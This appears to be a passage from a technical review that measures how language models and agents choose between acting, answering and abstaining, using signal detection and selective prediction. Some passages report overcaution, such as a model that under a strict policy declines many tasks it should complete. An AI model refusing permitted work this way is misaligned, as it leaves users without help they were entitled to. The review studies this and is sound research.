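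Liu and colleagues reran the whole test on three models with extra instructions. The mild version was one sentence that allowed the agent to ask a question or decline if it couldn't complete the request correctly or a detail was unclear. The strong version was a policy that required the agent to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. They wrote the strong version with the test's categories in mind.

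| Model | Instruction | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 91.7% | 44.0% | 1.49 | −0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mild | 86.8% | 65.5% | 1.72 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strong | 84.7% | 75.1% | 1.90 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 86.9% | 43.0% | 1.32 | −0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mild | 80.5% | 58.4% | 1.35 | −0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strong | 87.6% | 67.0% | 1.80 | −0.40 |
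| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76.1% | 79.0% | 1.73 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mild | 65.9% | 87.7% | 1.79 | +0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong | 56.4% | 92.9% | 1.77 | +0.65 |

One permissive sentence made Flash less inclined to act than Pro was without it (−0.42 against −0.56). Comparing the two tiers under different prompts could therefore give either order. The strong policy also raised d' for Flash and DeepSeek, which isn't surprising, since it specified what to look for. Opus, which started with a neutral criterion, became too cautious and declined many tasks it should have completed. The share of pairs in which it got both tasks right fell from 59% to 51%.

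The software that runs the agent matters too. When the researchers moved Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's own toolkit to the open-source OpenClaw, and also accessed the model through a different service, correct abstentions rose from 79% to 92% and completed tasks fell from 76% to 70%. GPT-5.5's results hardly changed after a similar move.

### Unequal spread

The d' and c values from *AgentAbstain* assume equal spread, an assumption that failed on factual questions in Cacioli's experiment. He measured how far it failed by plotting z(H) against z(FA) at many confidence cut-offs. The slope of the line estimates the spread for wrong answers divided by the spread for right ones, so equal spread gives a slope of 1. His three models had slopes between 0.52 and 0.84, with the two instruction-tuned models further from 1 than the raw one. Studies of human recognition memory typically find a slope of about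 0.8.

A slope of 0.6 is enough to make a change of cut-off look like a change of sensitivity. The slope is 0.6 if, for example, the evidence for wrong answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence for right answers has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67.

| Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' from the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 2.0 |
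| 0 | 88% | 50% | 1.2 |

The calculated d' falls by 40% even though only the cut-off has moved. If larger models did answer on weaker evidence, this error could make them look worse at separating questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. With a slope above 1, the error is reversed, and a model that starts answering on weaker evidence appears to gain sensitivity.

Dong and colleagues' results show this second case. After they trained Qwen3-8B to be readier to act, its d' rose by 0.72 on QuestBench, which tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve it. The AUROC, which needs no assumption about spread, fell by about 0.01. With the slope of 1.42 on that test, a cut-off shift as large as theirs would by itself raise d' by about 0.7. Anyone comparing model sizes by d' alone would have mistaken this shift for better judgement. The same error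 could affect the differences in d' between Claude's or Gemini's tiers, but one pair of rates per model isn't enough to check.

### Why sampling temperature doesn't isolate the criterion

In studies of people, experimenters can move the criterion by changing the payoffs. A listener who earns more for each hit will say yes more often without hearing any better. Before collecting data, Cacioli registered the prediction that sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, would likewise change the criterion but not sensitivity. He then asked each of his three models 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures.

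The prediction failed. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the raw Llama-3-8B's AUROC on trivia questions increased from 0.751 to 0.857, its criterion c moved from −2.51 to −1.43, and its share of right answers fell from 59% to 34%. AUROC and c also changed in the other models.

Raising the temperature can change a model's answer, and its confidence then applies to the new answer, whereas a listener hears the same tone whatever the payoff. Cacioli attributes the higher AUROC to the wider spread of probabilities at high temperatures, which pulled right and wrong answers further apart, so the increase doesn't mean that the model judged its knowledge better. Comparisons between model sizes should therefore keep the temperature fixed. FLIPACT's main results use a temperature of 0.7 for all but one model. *AgentAbstain* used 0 for most models but the developer's default for the GPT-5 series,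 which doesn't let users set the temperature.

Instructions didn't change the criterion alone in Cacioli's study either. Asking the two tuned models to be cautious made them refuse 8% to 11% of the questions, but c barely changed and sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25. In *AgentAbstain*, by contrast, cautious instructions changed the agents' c substantially and never lowered d'. The difference may come from the task or from the models, since Cacioli's had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

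Cacioli's measure of evidence, the average log-probability of the words in an answer, is high for fluent wording as well as for true statements. The models mostly gave correct answers from the question sets lower probabilities than their own wrong answers, but clearly higher probabilities than wrong answers drawn at random, with sensitivity between 1.7 and 3.4. A larger model may write more fluently as well as know more, so sensitivity measured this way could change with size for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. His study can't show whether it does, because all three models are about the same size. His c also describes how high the models' confidence was, not a choice between answering and abstaining.

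### Whether one decision predicts another

A model's criterion on FLIPACT mostly did not carry over to other tests, which limits what FLIPACT can show about abstention. Dong and colleagues compared 18 models on four outside tests of when to act. Sensitivity carried over well, with correlations of about 0.7 on three of the tests, even after controlling for model size. The correlations for the criterion were −0.01, −0.02, 0.19 and 0.51, and the last drops to 0.21 without the three models most ready to act.

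The direction of the size trend can differ between tests. On FLIPACT, the criterion, c, was slightly lower in the larger Qwen3.5 models than in the smaller ones. On When2Call, which tests when a model should call a tool, c rose from −0.71 at 4 billion parameters to −0.52 at 9 billion and +0.06 at 27 billion, so the largest model was the most reluctant to call one. In Qwen3, c was about the same at 4 and 8 billion parameters, lower at 14 billion and highest at 32 billion.

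The replies a model can choose from account for some of this. Dong and colleagues also tested JEV, a commercial model that returns the probability that a statement is true instead of writing text. When JEV judged only whether calling a tool was right, its c on When2Call was −1.15. When it could choose between calling, asking and declining, its c was +0.02, because it chose "ask" in most doubtful cases. Likewise, a factual test that allows only an answer or "I don't know" might give a different criterion from one that also lets a model hedge or ask a question.

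Still, the criteria on different tests seem to be related, even if what they share doesn't determine where a model starts on each one. When the researchers trained the four models to act more readily on FLIPACT, c moved in the same direction on all six outside tests they tried. Two of those tests have no yes-or-no answer, and on these the shift was larger than the one produced by a simple preference for "Yes".

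FLIPACT requires a model to judge a situation, for example by knowing what a humidifier does and noticing that the room is wet, whereas deciding whether to answer a factual question requires it to estimate whether its own answer is right. A large model might be much better than a small one at judging situations but no better at assessing its own answers. The rise in FLIPACT sensitivity is therefore good evidence that larger models judge situations better, but only indirect evidence about how well they assess their own answers.

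Some models have been tested on both acting and answering questions, and a small model can look cautious in one kind of test and reckless in the other. On FLIPACT, gpt-oss-20b has a criterion of +1.73, which means it is reluctant to approve an action. On the factual questions of AA-Omniscience, it abstained only about 5% of the time, and 84% of its answers were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained from far more of those questions than the larger Claude 4.5 models did, but as an agent it was readier to act than Opus 4.7.

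## What happens when models of different sizes answer the same share of questions

How often a model abstains depends on the test, the prompt and the software around it. To control for this, researchers can use selective prediction, in which they make each model answer every question, rank its answers by confidence and keep only the top share, called the coverage. They can then compare the errors of a small and a large model at the same coverage.

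A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate on answered questions, against coverage, the share of questions answered. At full coverage, selective risk is the model's ordinary error rate. At lower coverage, the model has dropped its least confident answers, so risk falls if its more confident answers are more often correct. A model that decides for itself when to abstain provides only one point on this plot. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that comparing such points is unfair when their coverages differ, and recommends adjusting a confidence threshold until the coverages match.

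### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a small and a large model each face 100 questions and may abstain. The small model answers 50 and gets 18 wrong, while the large one answers 95 and gets 27 wrong. The large model makes 50% more errors, and its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, is 84% compared with 26% for the small model.

Both models now have to answer every question, and we keep only each model's most confident answers. The table assumes that the answers each model gave when it could abstain were its most confident ones.

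| Answers kept | Small model: wrong | Large model: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 (36%) | 3 (6%) |
| 80 | 39 (49%) | 15 (19%) |
| 95 | 51 (54%) | 27 (28%) |
| 100 | 55 (55%) | 31 (31%) |

When the large model is limited to 50 answers, it gets 3 wrong. Without that limit, it made more errors than the small model because it answered more questions, and it could have avoided most of those errors by answering only the questions it ranked highest. It could answer 80 questions and still make fewer errors than the small model makes on 50.

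In this example, the large model answers some questions with a lower chance of being right than the small model had on questions it declined. The large model got 12 of its last 15 answers wrong, so it had a 20% chance of being right on them. The small model declined a block of 30 questions on which it had a 30% chance.

At 50 answers, the large model makes 15 fewer errors than the small one. At that coverage, d' is 1.0 for the small model and 1.8 for the large one. If the large model had a d' of only 1.0, it would get about 7 of its 50 answers wrong, so it avoids about 11 of the 15 errors by knowing more and about 4 by ranking its answers better.

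Published counts are sometimes enough to compare two models at the same coverage. On AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Opus answered twice as many questions as Claude 4.5 Haiku, with a lower selective risk (the share of given answers that are wrong). If Opus dropped half its answers at random, its risk would stay about the same, so it would make fewer errors than Haiku at Haiku's coverage. When the larger model has both higher coverage and higher risk, the comparison requires a risk-coverage curve.

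### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Operators usually care more about the error rate than about coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with high probability. The paper worked with image classifiers, but the method needs only a trained model, a confidence for each answer and labelled examples the model didn't see in training.

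The method sorts the examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. Suppose the model accepts n examples at that threshold and gets e of them wrong. The observed error rate, e/n, might be low by luck, so the method calculates a cautious upper bound, b, on the true rate. This is the rate at which e or fewer errors would be very unlikely:

sum from j = 0 to e of C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ/k

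Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and k is the number of thresholds the search will try. Dividing by k accounts for the greater chance that at least one threshold looks good by luck when the search tries several. If b is below the target, the method lowers the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 examples need 13 steps.

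The guarantee requires a lot of data when the target error rate is low. With 5,000 examples and a δ of 0.001, even a model that made no errors would need about 940 accepted examples to guarantee an error rate below 1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their thresholds on images they had set aside. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they set a target error rate of 2% and counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. The network ResNet-50 answered 59% of the test images with an error rate of 1.9%, while VGG-16 answered 54% with an error rate of 1.8%.

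The method could bring a small and a large language model to the same error rate, even if their confidence scores were on different scales. The models could then be compared by coverage, since a model that ranks its answers badly has to abstain more to meet the target error rate. If the ranking is bad enough, no threshold will meet the target.

### The area under the curve

The risk-coverage curves of two models can cross, so one model may have lower selective risk at low coverage and the other at high coverage. To summarise a curve in one number, researchers average the selective risk over all coverage levels. This gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and a lower value is better.

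A model can have a low AURC just because it is accurate. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, therefore subtract the area that a perfect ranking would leave. A perfect ranking puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one, so its risk is zero until coverage reaches the model's accuracy, and then rises to the ordinary error rate, r. The area under that curve is approximately

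perfect area = r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

A classifier with an error rate of about 29% has an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) of just under 0.05 even if it ranks its predictions perfectly. Subtracting this minimum from the measured AURC gives the excess AURC, or E-AURC, which is zero for a perfect ranking.

The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of accuracy completely. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, give the example of two models that assign the same confidence to every answer, so neither can rank at all. One is right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Their E-AURCs are about 0.32 and 0.18, which makes the accurate model look better at ranking. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) corrects this by dividing by the excess that a random ranking would have:

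normalised AURC = E-AURC / (r − perfect area)

This measure is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the model's accuracy. This matters when comparing model sizes, because a larger model's E-AURC can fall even if its ranking hasn't improved.

### What 523 image classifiers showed

Galil and colleagues measured accuracy and ranking in 523 ImageNet classifiers and found a correlation of 0.03 between accuracy and AUROC, so accuracy barely predicted how well a classifier ranked its answers. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate than ViT-B/32-SAM and had a better AURC, but it couldn't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

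Model size had no consistent effect on AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. The correlation between parameter count and AUROC was +0.50 in one group of vision transformers (ViT) and −0.63 in EfficientNetV2. In the XCiT family, it was −0.79 for models with ordinary training but +0.35 for models trained partly to imitate another network. A change in training can therefore reverse the relationship between size and ranking, at least in image classifiers. Some of these families are small, and their members can differ in more than size.

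### Language models at several sizes

Recent studies of language models mostly find lower risk in larger models at the same coverage. *Chinese Decision* provides one of the cleaner comparisons. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, all built on Qwen3.5 and trained to choose among listed options in Chinese. The test has about 305,000 questions with a single right answer, most of them medical. These are the shares of wrong answers:

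| Coverage | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 16.9% | 15.9% | 14.0% |

E-AURC also fell as model size increased, and the report concludes that larger models are better at ranking their own errors as well as more accurate. The normalised measure supports this, but the improvement is small. The table below compares the two measures and includes results for Gemma 3 from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025). The normalised values are calculated from the published accuracies and E-AURCs.

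| Models and test | Sizes (billions) | Error at full coverage | E-AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Decision, choices only | 0.8, 2, 4 | 16.9%, 15.9%, 14.0% | 0.019, 0.018, 0.015 | 0.123, 0.120, 0.114 |
| Chinese Decision, also trained to extract text | 0.8, 2, 4 | 16.5%, 15.0%, 13.1% | 0.018, 0.016, 0.014 | 0.117, 0.114, 0.110 |
| Gemma 3, ARC-Challenge | 4, 12 | 43.8%, 31.1% | 0.114, 0.091 | 0.352, 0.355 |
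| Gemma 3, MMLU | 4, 12 | 40.4%, 25.5% | 0.107, 0.082 | 0.347, 0.374 |

In the first row, E-AURC falls by 22% from the smallest model to the largest, but normalised AURC falls by only 7%. The smallest model in that row also had a different training objective. But all three models in the second row share one recipe, and the improvement there is about as small. Most of the gain in both rows therefore comes from accuracy.

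After normalising, the larger Gemma model's ranking is no better than the smaller model's on ARC-Challenge and slightly worse on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between a real and a perfect ranking to several sources, including ambiguous questions, the model's limited capacity and bad ordering. They conclude that greater capacity reduced the gap in Gemma. The larger model makes fewer errors at a given coverage because it is more accurate overall.

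The choice of questions can matter more than model size. Gemma 3 4B had an E-AURC of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the quarter with the most ambiguous questions. In *Chinese Decision*, the improvement was larger in law than on average. Normalised AURC for law was roughly 0.28, 0.33 and 0.24 at the three sizes, with the 4B model ranking its answers best and the 2B model worst.

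### When the confidence score hides what a model knows

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) compared two confidence scores on multiple-choice questions. One was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The other came from a probe, a small statistical model trained to predict errors from the language model's internal activity. The table shows AURC, multiplied by 100, for Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters.

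| Test | Output probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 16.5, 11.1, 7.3 | 14.9, 10.9, 5.3 |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 3.8, 2.4, 1.9 | 3.9, 2.2, 1.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 8.7, 3.1, 4.6 | 6.6, 2.8, 1.8 |
| HaluDial (dialogue) | 24.0, 16.0, 17.0 | 19.7, 12.1, 9.5 |
| HaluSum (summaries) | 30.3, 26.1, 25.6 | 20.7, 9.9, 8.8 |

The 72B model does worse than the 14B model on HellaSwag and HaluDial when answers are ranked by output probability, but better on every test when they are ranked by the probe. The probe doesn't change any answers, so the difference between the two columns comes from ranking alone. The largest model evidently contains information about its errors that its output probabilities don't show. However, the probe needs labelled examples, and Eusebi and colleagues trained a separate one for each model and task.

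When the 72B model's confidence was measured by its output probabilities, risk jumped at very low coverage on all five tests because some of its most confident answers were wrong. An operator who accepted only the most confident answers would get more errors than the rest of the risk-coverage curve suggests.

The choice of confidence score can also hide most of the difference between two model sizes. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge. When answers were ranked by the average log-probability of their words, the small model could answer 0.2% of the questions at a 10% error rate and the large one 0.9%. When each model checked its own answers instead, these figures rose to 9.6% and 46.3%.

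No single confidence score is best in every setting. For the 7B model on TruthfulQA, self-checking did worse than the answer's total log-probability. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that the E-AURC of Llama 3.2 3B on trivia questions ranged from 0.045 to 0.194, depending on the score.

Confidence scores may also improve with model size at different rates. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) found that stated confidence was noticeably worse in small models, while a score based on variation between sampled answers changed less regularly with size. The models ranged from Qwen3-4B to gpt-oss-120b, so the comparison mixes model families.

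Some confidence scores take too few distinct values for a threshold to set coverage precisely. If a model reports 95% confidence on 60 of 100 questions, a threshold must accept all 60 or none. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found models with zero coverage at every risk level it reported because so many of their confidence scores were tied. Researchers can compare two such models at equal coverage only at the few coverage levels both can reach.

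### Thresholds on new questions

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same source as the labelled examples, so a threshold chosen on trivia questions carries no guarantee for legal ones. The 4B model in *Chinese Decision* was overconfident by 2.9 points on general questions but slightly underconfident on financial ones, so the same threshold could produce different error rates in each. On one set of product-catalogue questions, the 4B model was less accurate than the 2B model (65% against 71%) and very badly calibrated. The report advises setting thresholds on labelled data from each application.

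A threshold can look better than it is if researchers choose it on the same questions they use for scoring, even when the subject doesn't change. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) compared this practice with fixing the threshold on separate data. With separate data and a target of 5% risk, Kev-9B's coverage fell from 12% to 2% on one test. JEV's coverage rose from 13% to 17%, but its actual risk was 5.8%, above the target. Many published figures for coverage at a given risk may therefore be too optimistic, and the bias could differ between small and large models.

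### Errors that a model repeats

As models grow, their remaining errors may be harder to detect. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked five Qwen2.5 and four Llama models trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They call an error self-consistent if all 15 samples give the same wrong answer, even in different words. Other errors became much rarer with size, but self-consistent ones stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

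Wrong answers that a model repeats every time are a serious problem for any score that relies on agreement between answers. Suppose a small model always repeats the same answer on 40 of 100 questions and a large one does so on 80, and each is wrong on 8 of those questions. All of these answers tie for the highest confidence, so no threshold can separate the wrong ones from the right ones. The lowest risk is therefore 20% for the small model and 10% for the large one. The large model is still safer at the same coverage, but neither can reach a risk of 5%.

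Other scores also did worse on self-consistent errors. For Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, a measure of how much the sampled answers varied in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 on ordinary errors but 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, and from 0.86 to 0.75 for a probe of its internal activity.

A second model can help detect a model's self-consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues combined their probe of Qwen2.5-7B with a probe of the Llama model's activity, the AUROC for detecting Qwen's self-consistent errors on science questions rose from 0.83 to 0.88.

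## Whether models move their threshold when errors cost more

In selective prediction, researchers choose a threshold and apply it to the model's confidence. A model that decides for itself when to abstain may not have a threshold, and if it does, the threshold may not move when a user says that errors are costly. This affects how to interpret differences between model sizes. If a large model abstains less than a small one by default but becomes just as cautious when told that errors are costly, its policy is adjustable, and its default abstention rate is weak evidence of how cautious it can be. If it doesn't adjust, the user has to find another way to make it cautious.

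### A penalty that rises from 1 to 3

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing, and the penalty for an error rises from 1 point to 3. By Chow's rule, the best threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.75. An invented model with perfect calibration faces 100 questions, 40 at a confidence of 0.9, 20 at 0.7, 20 at 0.55 and 20 at 0.3. It could respond in several ways:

| Policy | Threshold | Abstentions | Score |
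|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 0.5, then 0.75 | 20, then 60 | 42, then 24 |
| Partly compliant | 0.5, then 0.6 | 20, then 40 | 42, then 20 |
| Indifferent, with a low threshold | 0.5 both times | 20 both times | 42, then 4 |
| Indifferent, with a high threshold | 0.75 both times | 60 both times | 32, then 24 |

The compliant model and the last one behave identically at the higher penalty, so a high abstention rate under a single stated penalty doesn't show that a model is responding to the penalty. Testing that requires asking the same questions at two or more penalties.

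### Fitting a threshold to a model's choices

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-phase experiment testing whether models have such a threshold. In the first phase, models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four options each and no way to abstain. The researchers read each model's confidence from its output probabilities and rescaled it to match the model's accuracy on 1,000 other questions.

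In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts abstention from first-phase confidence:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × easiness)))

Easiness is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right. The model abstains half the time when the sum in the inner brackets is zero, which happens at

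confidence = −(b₀ + b₂ × easiness) / b₁

For Gemma 3 27B, b₀ is 2.692, b₁ is −5.575 and b₂ is −0.837. At the average easiness of 0.66, these coefficients give a threshold of 38.4%, which one of the paper's charts shows as 38.6%. At the same easiness, the predicted abstention rate falls gradually as confidence rises, from 74% at 20% confidence to 23% at 60% and 5% at 90%.

The published thresholds for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o are much higher, at 74% and 77%. GPT-4o's threshold depends on how the curve is fitted, since the coefficients for a curve with confidence alone put it at 56%. Confidence still predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, which cut its wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4% of all questions but also cut its right answers from 63.7% to 30.0%. Its accuracy on the questions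 it answered therefore rose only slightly, from 63.7% to 69.1%.

The third phase tested whether changing Gemma's internal confidence changes how often it abstains. Kumaran and colleagues took the model's average internal activity on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma answered new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered confidence the most, 7.0% when they raised it the most, and about 28% when they left it unchanged. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into abstention.

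This is good evidence that an internal signal drives the choice, but weaker evidence that the signal is purely confidence. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by how far the best answer's probability exceeded the abstain option's, so the added activity may include some preference for or against abstaining.

Confidence that models stated in words also helped predict abstention, though it was worse than output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which uses a similar two-step design, states the same contrast in its title. A threshold fitted to stated confidence may therefore partly reflect how willing the model already was to answer.

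### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They added T to the curve and divided the weight on confidence by the weight on T to get what they call the scale. The scale is how many points of increase in T one extra point of confidence offsets, so a model that followed the instruction would have a scale of 1.

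Gemma's scale was 0.66, so when its confidence rises by 10 points, the instructed threshold at which it abstains half the time rises by only 6.6 points. By the published estimate, Gemma at 80% confidence abstains half the time at an instructed threshold of 53.5%, while a compliant model would keep answering up to 80%. That estimate leaves out the easiness term, and including it for an average question raises the 53.5% to about 62%.

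The last column below shows how sharply a model reacts to the instruction, which the scale doesn't. For questions on which the model abstains half the time at an instructed threshold of 50%, the column gives the abstention rate that the fitted curve predicts at a threshold of 75%. A model that followed the instruction would abstain 100% of the time, and one that ignored it would stay at 50%.

| Model | Abstained when free to choose | Fitted threshold when free | Scale | Abstention after the instruction rises from 50% to 75% |
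|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 0.66 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 1.80 | 69% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 1.05 | 65% |

All three models partly comply. DeepSeek has the scale closest to 1 but reacts least, because it switches from answering to abstaining so gradually. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although even a random guess among four options would clear that threshold.

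Gemma abstained least by default and changed its abstention rate most when instructed, so its default rate was a poor guide to how much it could abstain. But with the wording used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show what it can do under favourable wording, and a typical user might see much less abstention.

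The fourth model, Qwen3-Next-80B, had a scale of 1.49. These results don't isolate the effect of size, because all four models come from different developers. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase. A threshold is hard to fit with so few abstentions, but excluding the model means that the evidence linking confidence to abstention comes only from models that abstain fairly often.

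### Stating the penalty and leaving the threshold to the model

A stated penalty is harder for a model to follow than a stated threshold, because the model must work out the threshold from the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt from 0 to 100 points, which should raise the confidence threshold for answering from 0 to 0.99. The models kept answering almost every question, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

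The models tested include one pair from a single family, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, nano's choices matched what its stated confidence implied on 19% of the questions, and mini's did on 26%. This probably doesn't mean that the larger model adjusts better, because a model that answers everything will match whenever it states very high confidence, and mini's average confidence was higher (67% against 51%).

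Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) provide three more pairs in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. They compared a prompt that didn't mention stakes with one that stated the points for right answers, errors and refusals. They also tried splitting the task into three separate prompts, in which the model answered, then estimated its confidence, then weighed the expected points. The table gives average points per question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 1 point for a right answer. The smaller model comes first in each cell.

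| Models | Stakes not mentioned, penalty 8 | Stakes stated, penalty 8 | Three steps, penalty 8 | Three steps, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | −4.39, −3.34 | −4.27, −3.21 | −0.97, −0.05 | −0.44, −1.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet | −4.67, −2.89 | −4.51, −2.50 | −3.13, −0.41 | −1.62, −0.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Pro | −3.70, −2.96 | −3.62, −2.72 | −1.18, −2.13 | −0.61, −0.96 |

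Refusing every question would have scored 0, so all six models answered far too often even when they were told the penalty. The larger model in each pair gained slightly more from being told it, but every gain was tiny, equivalent to turning errors into refusals on 1% to 5% of the questions. On a set of medical questions, the larger model gained more only in the Gemini pair.

Splitting the task helped much more, but larger models no longer consistently did better. At a penalty of 4, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash outscored their larger siblings, even though the larger models have more knowledge. GPT-4o improved greatly at a penalty of 8 but not at 4, possibly because its stated confidence is much the same on most questions. A model whose stated confidence is always 85% will answer everything at a penalty of 4, where the threshold is 0.80, and nothing at 8, where it is 0.89.

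When a right answer earned nothing and an error lost a point, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. They refused 93% to 99% of the time in a pure gamble with the same payoffs and no question to answer, so they could do the arithmetic when it was the only task. Wu, Tam and colleagues conclude that models struggle to answer, judge their confidence and weigh the payoffs all in a single reply.

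### Penalties and rewards for abstaining

The side of the payoff that changes also matters. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, announced a reward for abstaining as well as a penalty for errors, and asked for a best guess after every abstention. This second answer makes it possible to calculate d' and c. If a right answer earns r, an error loses k and an abstention earns a, the best threshold is (a + k)/(r + k). These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects:

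| Points for right, wrong, abstaining | Best threshold | Answered, if it would be right | Answered, if it would be wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 0.70 | 90% | 52% | 1.23 | −0.66 |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 0.01 | 94% | 60% | 1.32 | −0.91 |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 0.99 | 91% | 53% | 1.25 | −0.69 |
| +1, −1, +40 | Never answer | 68% | 22% | 1.22 | +0.15 |

Raising the penalty for errors a hundredfold left GPT-5 mini's criterion almost unchanged, while raising the reward for abstaining a hundredfold moved it by 0.8. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both cases. The model's threshold can therefore be shifted, but simply warning it that errors are heavily penalized has little effect. Even the large reward worked only partly, since a model that fully followed the incentive would have stopped answering.

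The rest of the prompt also had a large effect. The full I-CALM prompt asks for a confidence score and lists principles such as telling the truth. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. Without the request for a confidence score, it answered 25%. Zong and colleagues tested other small models, but no two sizes from the same family.

### Stated rules in open models of two sizes

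Moon tested compliance most directly. The main experiments used 1,000 short factual questions and twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of tuning. The prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for abstaining. Compared with abstaining, a right answer gains 1 − t points and a wrong answer loses t, so t = 0.5 and t = 0.75 are equivalent to error penalties of 1 and 3 on a scale where a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0.

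With this rule alone, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by an average of 5.5 percentage points, although a higher threshold should raise it. On 13.5% of the questions, the models made choices that a model following the rule with stable confidence never would, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. When Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention at t = 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one point.

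Moon also tried the penalty wording from the worked case. OLMo 3 7B answered 40.4% of the questions when an error lost it 1 point and 42.2% when an error lost it 3.

Additional tests on 500 of the questions include larger models. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which the prompt gave the model one of its own answers and the probability that the answer was right, and the model only had to give that answer or abstain. A score of 1 means that the model applied the threshold perfectly, and 0 means that it ignored the threshold.

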